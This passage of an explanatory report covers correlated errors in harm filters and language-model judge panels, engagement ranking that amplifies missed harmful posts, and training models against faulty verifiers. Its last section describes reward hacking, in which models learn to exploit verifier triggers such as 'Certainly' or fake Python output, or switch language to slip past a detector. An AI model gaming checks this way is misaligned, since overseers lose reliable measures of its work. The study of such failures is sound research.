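The harmful items a filter misses score higher on engagement than the ones it catches when harmful items with lower harm scores get more engagement. Törnberg's curve would produce this pattern if filters easily catch the most abusive posts and miss moderately abusive ones. If engagement kept rising with severity, the filter would remove the most engaging posts and leave less engaging ones.

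Suppose the 100 missed items score 1.5 points above benign items on average instead of 1, with the same spread. With the ranker's cut-off at 3, a missed item has a 6.7% chance of appearing, up from 2.3%. The feed shows 6.7 harmful items and the same 132 benign ones, so the harmful share rises from 1.7% to about 4.8%. At a cut-off of 4, the harmful share rises from 4.2% to about 17%.

The filter still misses 10% of harmful items, but it now protects the top of the feed less. If all 1,000 harmful items still have an average score of 1, the 900 that the filter catches must average about 0.94. About 25 harmful items score above 3 and would reach viewers without the filter, which catches 18 of them. So the filter removes 90% of all harmful items but only about 73% of those that would have reached viewers.

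A stricter threshold could make up for this. To reduce the harmful share of items scoring above 3 to 1%, the filter would have to miss only about 1.9% of harmful items, compared with 5.9% when the missed items' scores averaged 1. With the harm-score distributions assumed earlier, it would then stop about 6,200 benign items a day instead of 990. This assumes that the remaining missed items would be no more engaging than before.

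### Two filters in a row

A platform can instead add a second filter to check whatever the first one passes. A harmful item then gets through only if both filters miss it. If each filter misses a share *b* of harmful items, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

joint miss rate = *b*² + *r* × *b* × (1 − *b*)

The first term is the joint miss rate for independent filters. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often the two filters miss the same item than they would by chance. With *b* at 10%, the formula gives:

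| Correlation *r* | Joint miss rate | Second filter's miss rate on items the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

If tested on all harmful items, the second filter would miss 10% of them in every row. In the running example, suppose the misses still average 1.5. Adding the second filter would then reduce the harmful share above a score of 3 from 4.8% to 0.5% if its misses were independent of the first filter's, but only to about 2.7% at *r* = 0.5.

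Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the limit for unequal miss rates. The joint miss rate, meaning how often both miss the same item, cannot exceed the smaller of the two individual rates. With individual rates of 10% and 5%, the joint rate is 0.5% if the misses are independent, but it can be as high as 5% if they are not.

The second filter also stops benign items, and no later stage restores them. Armano (2016), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Progressive Filtering*, notes the same drawback in chains of text classifiers, where early errors usually can't be recovered. If each filter wrongly stops 1% of benign items, independently of the other, the pair stops almost 2%. At *r* = 0.5, the platform would still lose that many benign items, but the second filter would reduce misses by only half as much as an independent one would.

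Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. For example, two filters trained on the same labelled data might both be unable to read a certain language. Suppose both filters always miss the same 5% of harmful items, and each independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each filter's overall miss rate is then 10%, the joint miss rate is about 5.3%, and *r* is about 0.47. A third filter with the same blind spot would lower the joint miss rate only to 5.0%, and adding more such filters could not bring it below 5%.

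### Correlated errors among language-model judges

In an October 2026 survey of answer checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, write that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes. The finding comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Across pairs of models, the average correlation between errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

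effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges this gives 2.18, and a panel of any size could not exceed about 2.6 at the same average correlation. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

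Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of these errors are debatable. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. It had 1.99 on RewardBench, where the task is to choose the better of two responses. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

Other tests also found overlapping errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark collection, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if both were accurate overall. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the models' majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

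Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models both accepted a false claim. They read each model's verdict with probes, simple classifiers trained on its internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation also fell, but joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

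Mixing model families has only a small benefit because much of the joint error comes from the models' individual error rates, which mixing does not reduce. Under the formula, halving the correlation in the two-filter example at *r* = 0.5 would lower the joint miss rate from 5.5% to 3.3%, but halving each filter's miss rate would lower it to 2.6%. Gorbett and colleagues also found that joint errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets, so an average is a poor guide to any particular pair.

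Measuring how often two models share an error normally requires labelled examples, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to get a lower bound without them. They show both models two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, it detected between 30% and 78% of the joint errors in the models' direct answers, depending on the dataset. Most harmful posts have no such natural opposite, so the method would be hard to apply to a harm filter.

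None of these correlation studies tested harm filters. However, Hu released each moderator's decision on every item in *Safety-Flag*, so researchers could calculate the correlation between any two moderators' misses.

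## Engagement ranking of harmful items that passed the filter

When a platform lowers a post's ranking score because the post looks harmful, it is in effect adding a second filter. If the penalty comes from the same classifier as the first filter, both filters miss almost the same posts. Harmful posts that pass the first filter therefore also escape most of the penalty, and the ranker sorts them mainly by engagement.

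### How a feed scores a post

Platforms need rankers because users post far more than anyone can read. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* puts the volume on X at about 400 million new posts a day, while a user reads a few hundred.

Allen, in *Why Is Instagram Search More Harmful Than Google Search?*, sketches the ranking step for Instagram search. Allen is a data scientist who used to work on Instagram's recommendations and co-founded the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit. In this sketch, the system finds the posts that contain the search term. For each post, it estimates the probability that the user will engage with it, for example by liking it or commenting on it, and the probability that it violates a policy. It then sorts the posts by a score such as

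score = P(engagement) − 10 × P(violating)

The formula is an illustration, and Instagram's real weights are not public. A feed like X's would use its weighted sum of predictions in place of P(engagement).

Suppose the platform also removes any post that the classifier rates at least 90% likely to violate a policy. Three posts remain:

| Post | P(engagement) | P(violating) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
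| Harmful, missed by the classifier | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Harmful, suspected by the classifier | 0.30 | 0.60 | −5.70 |

The two harmful posts are equally engaging, but the one the classifier missed ranks first and the one it rated more likely to violate ranks last. The classifier's low estimate for the missed post both saves it from removal and reduces its penalty to 0.05 points. An estimate above 0.021 would have put it below the holiday photo. With a weight of 10, any post rated more than 10% likely to violate has a negative score, however engaging it is. The harmful posts near the top are therefore mostly ones that the classifier rated very unlikely to violate.

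The penalty still helps with near misses. Suppose the classifier in the running example gives accurate probabilities, with its harm scores distributed as before. The median harmful item among the 900 it catches then has a 91% chance of violating, and the median among the 100 it misses has a 1.8% chance. The formula would subtract 9.1 points from the caught item's score and 0.18 from the missed item's. A loss of 0.18 matters if most posts score between 0 and 0.3. But 23 of the missed items would lose less than 0.05 points, while about 4,300 benign items would lose more than 0.05.

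Allen tested Instagram's ranking in early 2024 with a single query, "bulimia". Three of the top 15 results contained images that an eating-disorder charity's guidelines advise against sharing. A Google search restricted to Instagram pages returned mostly treatment centers and charities, so suitable posts existed and Instagram's ranker had placed other posts above them. Eleven of the 15 results were in Spanish, although Allen's app was set to English. Allen suggests that the Spanish classifier may have been weaker, but notes that Spanish posts on the subject may have been more numerous or more engaging.

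Allen also describes how platforms could themselves group posts by predicted engagement and calculate what share of each group violates the rules. If the share rises with predicted engagement, the ranker amplifies harm. Staff would have to label a random sample from each group by hand, because a count of detected violations leaves out those the classifier missed.

### Why changing the weights may not help

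In a weighted sum, a high prediction can make up for a low one. With X's 2023 weights, an extra 27 percentage points in the predicted probability of a like added as much to the score as one extra point in that of a reply. Li and Gao argue that this favors misinformation, which attracts quick reactions more readily than considered responses. They compared tweets about the 2024 US election with equal total engagement. Of the replies, reposts and quotes combined, replies made up 33% on tweets linking to low-credibility sites and 46% on tweets linking to mainstream news.

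Li and Gao then rebuilt the ranker in a simulation and tried 2,083 sets of weights. About three-quarters of them shifted exposure toward the low-credibility tweets. The weights that X published in August 2026 made no statistically significant difference. The sets that shifted exposure away from those tweets the most also drastically reordered the feed, and the best of them put all the weight on quotes.

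The argument assumes that a reply is a sign of thought, but people also reply to posts they object to. A study of X users' values suggests that this could be a separate problem.

### Ranked feeds compared with followed accounts

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked timeline with a chronological one. In February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Users then answered questions about all of these tweets, shown in random order. The table gives the average difference between the ranked and chronological timelines, in standard deviations.

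| Rating by the user | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the user felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that a random tweet from the ranked timeline was angrier than a random one from the chronological timeline about 63% of the time. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Users said they felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

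The last row of the table bears on whether engagement is a poor proxy. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the political tweets the ranker chose less than those in the chronological selection. Milli and colleagues then sorted each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user wanted to see tweets like them, and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking. It was also less hostile, almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

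This study directly measures amplification relative to a chronological feed, but for divisive content, most of which Twitter's rules allow. The measurement also combines the effects of two components, because the ranked timeline could include tweets from accounts the user did not follow. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used a baseline closer to what enters the ranker. The researchers recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024 and collected each user's ranked feed and the posts from accounts the user followed. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, such as caring or tradition. The researchers then estimated which values made a followed account's post more likely to appear in the ranked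 feed, and compared these with the values users said they held.

Users followed accounts that shared their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values the ranker promoted correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication again found a mismatch for Democrats but a slight match for Republicans.

Users' own behavior may explain this. The posts they liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. If people reply to argue, a ranker that weights replies heavily will show them more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that still needs a causal test. They had engagement data from only 149 participants, and replies made up 6.8% of it.

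If the hypothesis is right, a high weight on replies would boost posts that provoke confrontation as well as posts that provoke thought. Li and Gao's proposal to require predicted replies or quotes before a post can spread widely might then suppress some misinformation but promote quarrels.

Neither experiment counted posts that broke the rules. Li and Gao's data come closer to measuring a harmful category. Their sample contained 18,884 original tweets linking to sites on either their low- or high-credibility list. Overall, the average low-credibility tweet received a third as many views as the average high-credibility one, and low-credibility tweets received 20.6% of all the views. These figures imply that low-credibility tweets made up about 44% of the sample, so their share of views was less than half their share of tweets, an amplification factor of about 0.47.

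That factor covers everything between posting and viewing, including the larger followings of mainstream news outlets. It could have been the same even if the ranker favored low-credibility tweets over others with similar audiences. Li and Gao's claim concerns this narrower advantage, and their evidence for it comes from the simulation.

### Audits with test accounts

Researchers outside a platform usually can't see the candidates that its ranker rejected, so many create test accounts and record what the platform shows those accounts. This measures exposure, and researchers have to infer amplification from how exposure changes over time or differs between accounts.

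The largest recent example is *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, in which Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak ran automated YouTube accounts in 18 experimental conditions, with 1,000 accounts in each. Every account first watched about 100 videos, of which 0%, 25% or 50% were harmful. It then chose one video from each of 30 rounds of recommendations, favouring those higher on the list. A classifier labelled a video as harmful if its title and description suggested that it contained hate, sexual material or physical harm.

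For accounts that received YouTube's recommendations unaltered, 8.5% of homepage videos were harmful after 30 rounds, compared with 0.9% of those in the "Up Next" queue beside a video. The harmful share of the homepage rose by 2.5 percentage points for accounts with a clean history and by 0.6 points for those with a 25% harmful history, but fell by 1.7 points for those with a 50% harmful history.

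The rise for clean accounts is notable because their videos were chosen only by position, not by any preference for harmful content. But without knowing what share of the videos YouTube could have recommended were harmful, we can't tell whether 8.5% is more or less than a neutral selection would contain. Some of the 8.5% may also be harmless videos that the classifier mislabeled, since nearly all the videos were harmless.

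Searching for harmful content on TikTok had little lasting effect on the feed. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), test accounts with different ages and countries scrolled through the feed, searched for harmful keywords, and scrolled again. Between 35% and 56% of the search results were harmful, but the share of harmful videos in the feed afterward was within a few percentage points of its earlier level. The audit lasted five days, so it could not detect slower changes.

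The same audit separated videos that TikTok bans for everyone from those it restricts only for minors. Minors' feeds contained fewer restricted videos, as they should, but no fewer banned ones. In the worst case, banned videos made up about 15% of those shown during scrolling to an account registered as a 13-year-old's. If the auditors' language model labelled them correctly, these were false acceptances, because the videos are banned for all ages.

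How users respond to videos appears to affect their feeds more than what they search for. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) created TikTok accounts that searched either for help with mental health or for expressions of distress. Accounts that engaged with the resulting videos soon had feeds full of the subject, whichever search they had started with. Those that had searched for help saw more supportive videos at first, but continued to see potentially harmful ones, including material about suicide and self-harm. Accounts that avoided the subject saw much less of it, though still some.

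Because these accounts differed in behavior, the comparison isolates an effect of personalization, but it does not show whether the ranker favors harmful videos over supportive ones on the same subject. If the ranker only shows more videos on a topic, the harmful share within that topic could stay the same while a user's total exposure to harmful videos grows.

The problem may be worse for younger users. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites an experiment on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in which harmful content appeared sooner and more often on accounts registered as 13-year-olds than on those of older users.

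### The reply from platform researchers

Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, dispute the idea that platforms simply maximize engagement. Several of them worked on Instagram's policies at the time. They point out that feeds also use surveys and each post's subject and age, and that Instagram won't recommend some sensationalist or misleading posts however much engagement they attract. They argue that a company that wants its platform to last has reason to look beyond immediate reactions, but accept that relying too heavily on engagement can encourage sensational content.

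Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at their workshop used surveys about individual posts in their ranking. They also report that in 2020, Facebook and Instagram moved some users to chronological feeds. The share of those users' views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Relative to the chronological feeds, normal ranking therefore had an amplification factor of about 0.6 for these sources on Facebook and about 0.8 on Instagram. Twitter users with a chronological feed also had an 8% higher rate of "marginally abusive" views.

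These results contradict the claim that ranked feeds always amplify bad content. They don't show that ranking by engagement is harmless, because the rankers also used quality scores and penalties, and the feed they were compared with lacked most of those penalties.

Evidence also supports the argument about long-term interests. Facebook withheld some of its quality terms from a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, with about 0.4% more views, but after two years they were less active. Cunningham and colleagues write that experiments to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. A team relying on such an experiment could easily conclude that quality terms reduce engagement, and remove them.

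The platform researchers are right that feeds use more than engagement, but the extra signals have not solved the problem. Milli and colleagues and Epstein and colleagues tested the rankers that Twitter and X ran, with all their signals, and still found that they promoted posts at odds with what users said they wanted or valued. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

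Signals also differ in whether they can correct a classifier's mistake. Instagram's rule against recommending misleading posts covers only posts identified as misleading, so a missed post remains eligible. Survey responses measure something different from the classifier and may catch posts that it passed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

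### Facebook's failure to demote flagged posts

The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) describes an incident in which Facebook's filter worked but its ranking penalty failed. Outside fact-checkers had reviewed posts from accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation, and the News Feed was supposed to show those posts to fewer people. In October 2021, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. The ranker was distributing the posts instead of suppressing them, and their views rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The surge subsided after a few weeks but returned repeatedly until engineers fixed the fault on March 11, 2022.

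According to the internal report that The Verge obtained, the system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until the autumn of 2021.

In terms of Allen's formula, the estimate of P(violating) was right, but the ranker did not subtract the penalty properly. With no penalty, the suspected post in the table would score 0.30, higher than both of the others. The link between the flag and the score failed, and the engagement predictions then gave the posts their extra reach.

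Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed that demotion had been inconsistent on five occasions, and said that this coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". It attributed the problem to a software bug, and said that the bug had no meaningful long-term effect and did not affect posts that met its threshold for deletion. According to *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022), Meta also said that only a "very small" number of posts are eligible for demotion. Carpenter objects that Meta gave no data for this, and that the published account omits how many posts were involved and how many extra views they received.

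This is the only one of the three cases in which the company measured how the failure affected views. The 30% figure is a peak and applies to accounts that Facebook had marked as repeat offenders. If the bug switched demotion off entirely, the figure implies that demotion normally removes about 23% of such posts' views, a far milder penalty than the one in Allen's formula, which sends any suspected post to the bottom. But the bug may have disabled demotion only partly, in which case the normal effect is larger. According to the internal report, up to half of all News Feed views were exposed to potential "integrity risks", but this doesn't mean that half of the views were of harmful posts.

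### Scam advertising at Meta

Advertisements go through a separate pipeline in which advertisers submit ads, a fraud classifier filters them, and an auction ranks those that pass by how much each advertiser bids and how likely the user is to respond. In November 2025 Reuters published *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*, an investigation by Jeff Horwitz based on internal company documents.

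According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. It charged higher prices to suspects below that threshold to discourage them from advertising. Users who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because Meta's system personalizes ads to users' interests.

This can happen even when the classifier's estimates are accurate. Suppose it rates 1,000 advertisers as 90% likely to be fraudulent. About 900 of them are fraudulent, and the 95% threshold lets all 1,000 continue. The benefit is that about 100 honest advertisers keep their accounts. With a 90% threshold, Meta would have banned all 1,000.

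The higher price acts like the penalty in a feed's score, and whether it keeps a scam out depends on how well the scam performs in the auction. Suppose the auction multiplies each bid by the probability of a click. If a scam ad has a 3% chance of a click and an honest ad has a 1% chance, the scam wins at equal bids. Meta would have to cut the value of the scam's bid by more than two-thirds for the honest ad to win, and a scammer with large profits could respond by bidding more.

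Personalization then concentrates the surviving ads on the people most likely to respond. When someone clicks on a fake investment offer, the ranker counts the click as interest in investment offers and shows that person similar ads, even though someone who clicks on one scam may be especially vulnerable to the next.

The documents also contained a projection that about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate rough and overly inclusive, and said it counted many legitimate ads. He also said the documents presented a selective view of the company's approach. Meta said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that it had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025.

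Neither side's figures measure amplification. The projection concerns revenue, and the fall in reports could reflect fewer scams or fewer people reporting them. To calculate an amplification factor, Meta would have to compare the fraudulent share of ads entering the auction with the fraudulent share of ads that users saw. Users who click on scam ads are shown more of them, which suggests that the factor is above 1 for those users, but its size is unknown.

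### AI-generated antisemitic posts on Instagram

Image and video models have made it easy to produce hateful posts in large numbers, so more of them can enter the pipeline. *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers a November 2026 report by the Nexus Project, a group that researches antisemitism. The group opened several new Instagram accounts and searched for terms related to Jewish people. On one account, the first result for "synagogue" was an AI-generated video of a rabbi welcoming the Antichrist, with over a million views. After the researchers watched antisemitic videos for less than an hour, nearly every post in the account's feed was antisemitic.

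Harrison Dupré, a reporter, repeated some of the searches with another account and found similar material, much of it AI-generated. The next day, that account's feed contained even more hateful posts.

The Nexus Project blames Meta's decision in January 2025 to reduce moderation and rely more on users to report problems. There is separate evidence that the filter failed. The Forward's *Moderation cuts leave most extremist, antisemitic content on Instagram unchecked, ADL finds* reports that Instagram left up 93% of the hateful and extremist content that researchers at the Anti-Defamation League, a group that fights antisemitism, had reported to it. The researchers had already alerted Instagram to this content, so an automated classifier missing it can't be the whole explanation. Some of the content may have been allowed under Meta's rules.

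Meta replied that the Nexus Project's report contained inaccuracies and misrepresented Meta's standards, and that the company had not removed any protections specific to antisemitism. It also said the prevalence of hateful conduct, meaning the share of all views that go to posts violating its policy, had stayed consistent since 2025.

That figure and the Nexus Project's findings can both be correct. If one user in 10,000 had a feed that contained only hateful posts, and everyone viewed the same number of posts, those feeds would add only 0.01 percentage points to prevalence. An average over all users is therefore a poor measure of how fast a particular account's feed can change. It is evidence against a large general increase, but only for posts that Meta counts as violations.

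The ranker's role here is an inference. The test accounts had deliberately watched antisemitic videos, and any system that responds to a user's interests would have shown them more. JNS's *Instagram algorithm steers users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog says* describes a test by Combat Antisemitism Movement researchers that avoids this objection. Their accounts engaged only with mainstream self-improvement content but soon received antisemitic posts as well. To show that engagement ranking was responsible, the researchers would also have needed matching accounts that received a chronological or random selection from the same pool. The view counts of the AI-generated videos don't show that ranking was responsible either, since people can also reach a video through searches or links from friends.

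## Training a model against a faulty checker

Training changes the generator itself, while a ranker or a best-of-N picker only selects among its candidates. If developers train a model on the verdicts of a verifier that accepts some wrong answers, the model can learn to produce more of those answers. Errors that were rare before training can then make up most of its output. When training raises the score but the intended result stalls or gets worse, this is called reward hacking.

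Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured an early form of this in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment and optimized language models against smaller reward models trained to imitate it. With more optimization, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, but those from the large model rose and then fell. Developers have since come to rely heavily on verifiers that are ordinary programs, such as answer keys and software tests, which many people assumed would be hard to game.

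### How training uses the verdicts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
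4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the average reward is 0.25, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the verifier accepts or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

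An accepted wrong answer gets the same reinforcement as an accepted right one, because the procedure has no other information about correctness.

### Random errors and Youden's J

Let *c* again be the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer and *f* its false acceptance rate. If its errors are random, a right answer earns *c* on average and a wrong one earns *f*. Subtracting the group average removes whatever reward all the answers share, so only the difference matters:

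*J* = *c* − *f* = 1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate

This quantity is Youden's J. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. At 0.5 the model still learns in the right direction, but about half as fast. At 0 it learns nothing, and below 0 it learns to give wrong answers. Learning speed is exactly proportional to J when the program only subtracts the average reward, but dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.

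Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500. A rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was 0.90 for the rule-based verifier and about 0.50 for the judge.

Resampling without training depends on the ratio of *c* to *f*, whereas training with random errors depends on their difference, J. A strict verifier that accepts 40% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones is therefore excellent for resampling, because its ratio is 40, but slow to train with, because its J is only 0.39.

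Models can learn even when many of the checker's verdicts are wrong. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which lowered J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. When they reversed half of the rewards, J was 0 and the model didn't learn.

The formula has limits. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. With a fixed number of training steps and a penalty for moving away from the original model, random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. At a J of 0.3 on programming tasks, a model scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections. But *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi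 and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on school mathematics in which false rejections were more damaging.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

A model cannot make a checker's random errors more frequent by changing what it writes, because those errors occur regardless of the answer. But many real errors are triggered by particular features of the answer. For example, some language-model judges accept almost anything that begins with a phrase such as "Thought Process:".

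Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and any wrong answer that contains a certain phrase. If the phrase appears in 5% of the model's wrong answers, the false acceptance rate is 5%, and J, the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate, is 0.95, which looks excellent. But writing the phrase earns a full reward and may be much easier than solving the problem. Once the model writes it every time, the false acceptance rate is 100% and J is 0.

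Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so the researchers could plant errors in the verifier used for training and still measure true accuracy at every step. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps. At each step, the model gave four answers to each of 64 new problems. The table shows each trained model's accuracy on 500 further problems.

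| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
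| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning. OLMo's result of 80.0% was a larger loss. Either it needed more training steps or the errors lowered its final performance. The formatting error did little harm because the models learned to avoid the mark.

Training plateaued with the verifiers that accepted near misses or the word "Certainly". With near misses, the false acceptance rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, and learning stalled. With "Certainly", the models opened their answers with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic.

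The "python" verifier caused a collapse. The models wrote what looked like Python code, rather than just inserting the word into their usual working, and made up its output because they couldn't run it. For the sum above, one model gave about −33, but the right answer is 79.637.

Before training, Qwen was right 20.6% of the time at the training run's sampling setting. Training with the "python" verifier raised wrong answers from 79.4% to 99.4% of the output, an amplification factor of about 1.25. The factor was about 0.45 with "Certainly" and 0.18 with the correct verifier. So the plateau was an improvement on the untrained model, though not necessarily a large one, because the untrained model was right 53.3% of the time when the researchers made its sampling less random.

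### What decides between a plateau and a collapse

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with two quantities. The initial trigger frequency is the share of the untrained model's answers that contain the trigger. The conditional advantage is the average advantage those answers would have under a perfect verifier. It is positive if they tend to be better than the model's other answers to the same problems, and negative if they tend to be worse.

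To test the explanation, the researchers chose 51 three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5–15% of its answers. They trained one model for each phrase, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing it. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Accepted phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
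| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage spreads along with correct working, so accuracy levels off. If its conditional advantage is negative, the phrase competes with right answers for reinforcement. "Let me verify" was rare enough to disappear as the model learned to solve the problems, but "Reason step by" was about twice as common and spread until the model mostly repeated its instructions, which contain the phrase.

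A model can't learn to exploit a verifier's error if it never writes the word that triggers it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the trigger word, "python", during training, and its accuracy rose as if the verifier had been correct. The trigger must also work reliably. When the verifier accepted only half of the wrong answers containing "python", the models did not exploit the error.

Error rates measured before training predicted these outcomes poorly. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, the false acceptance rate started lower than when they accepted both sides, yet the final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo. Another verifier rejected every right answer written in English, so its false rejection rate began near 100%, but both models still learned to do the sums. Qwen avoided rejection by switching to Chinese, and OLMo did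 so by adding repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

The main results held across three random seeds, other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they all come from a single arithmetic task with planted errors. Measuring the conditional advantage also requires knowing the trigger and having a trusted verifier for a sample of answers. Developers may lack such a verifier for the tasks where they most need one.

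### Inheriting errors or amplifying them

Researchers disagree about whether training amplifies the errors a verifier accepts or passes on those the original model already made. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes evidence for both. In a comparison of weak and strengthened software tests, a trained model's wrong programs were ones the original model had already been writing. But other experiments found clear amplification. In one cited by Gupta and Joshi, six models first learned from a set of examples in which only 1.2% contained hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

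Theory favors inheritance, under an assumption about how training ends. Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model's answers drift away from those of the original model. If *β* is the weight of the penalty and training reaches the best possible balance between reward and penalty, then

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward ÷ *β*)

Every accepted answer has a reward of 1, so training filters out rejected answers and raises the probability of all accepted answers by the same factor. Suppose the original model gives a right answer 30% of the time, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 10% of the time, and a rejected answer 60% of the time. With *β* at 0.5, these become about 62%, 21% and 17%. As *β* approaches zero, they approach 75%, 25% and 0%. Right answers outnumber accepted wrong ones by three to one throughout. Resampling with this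 verifier would also reach at most 75% right answers.

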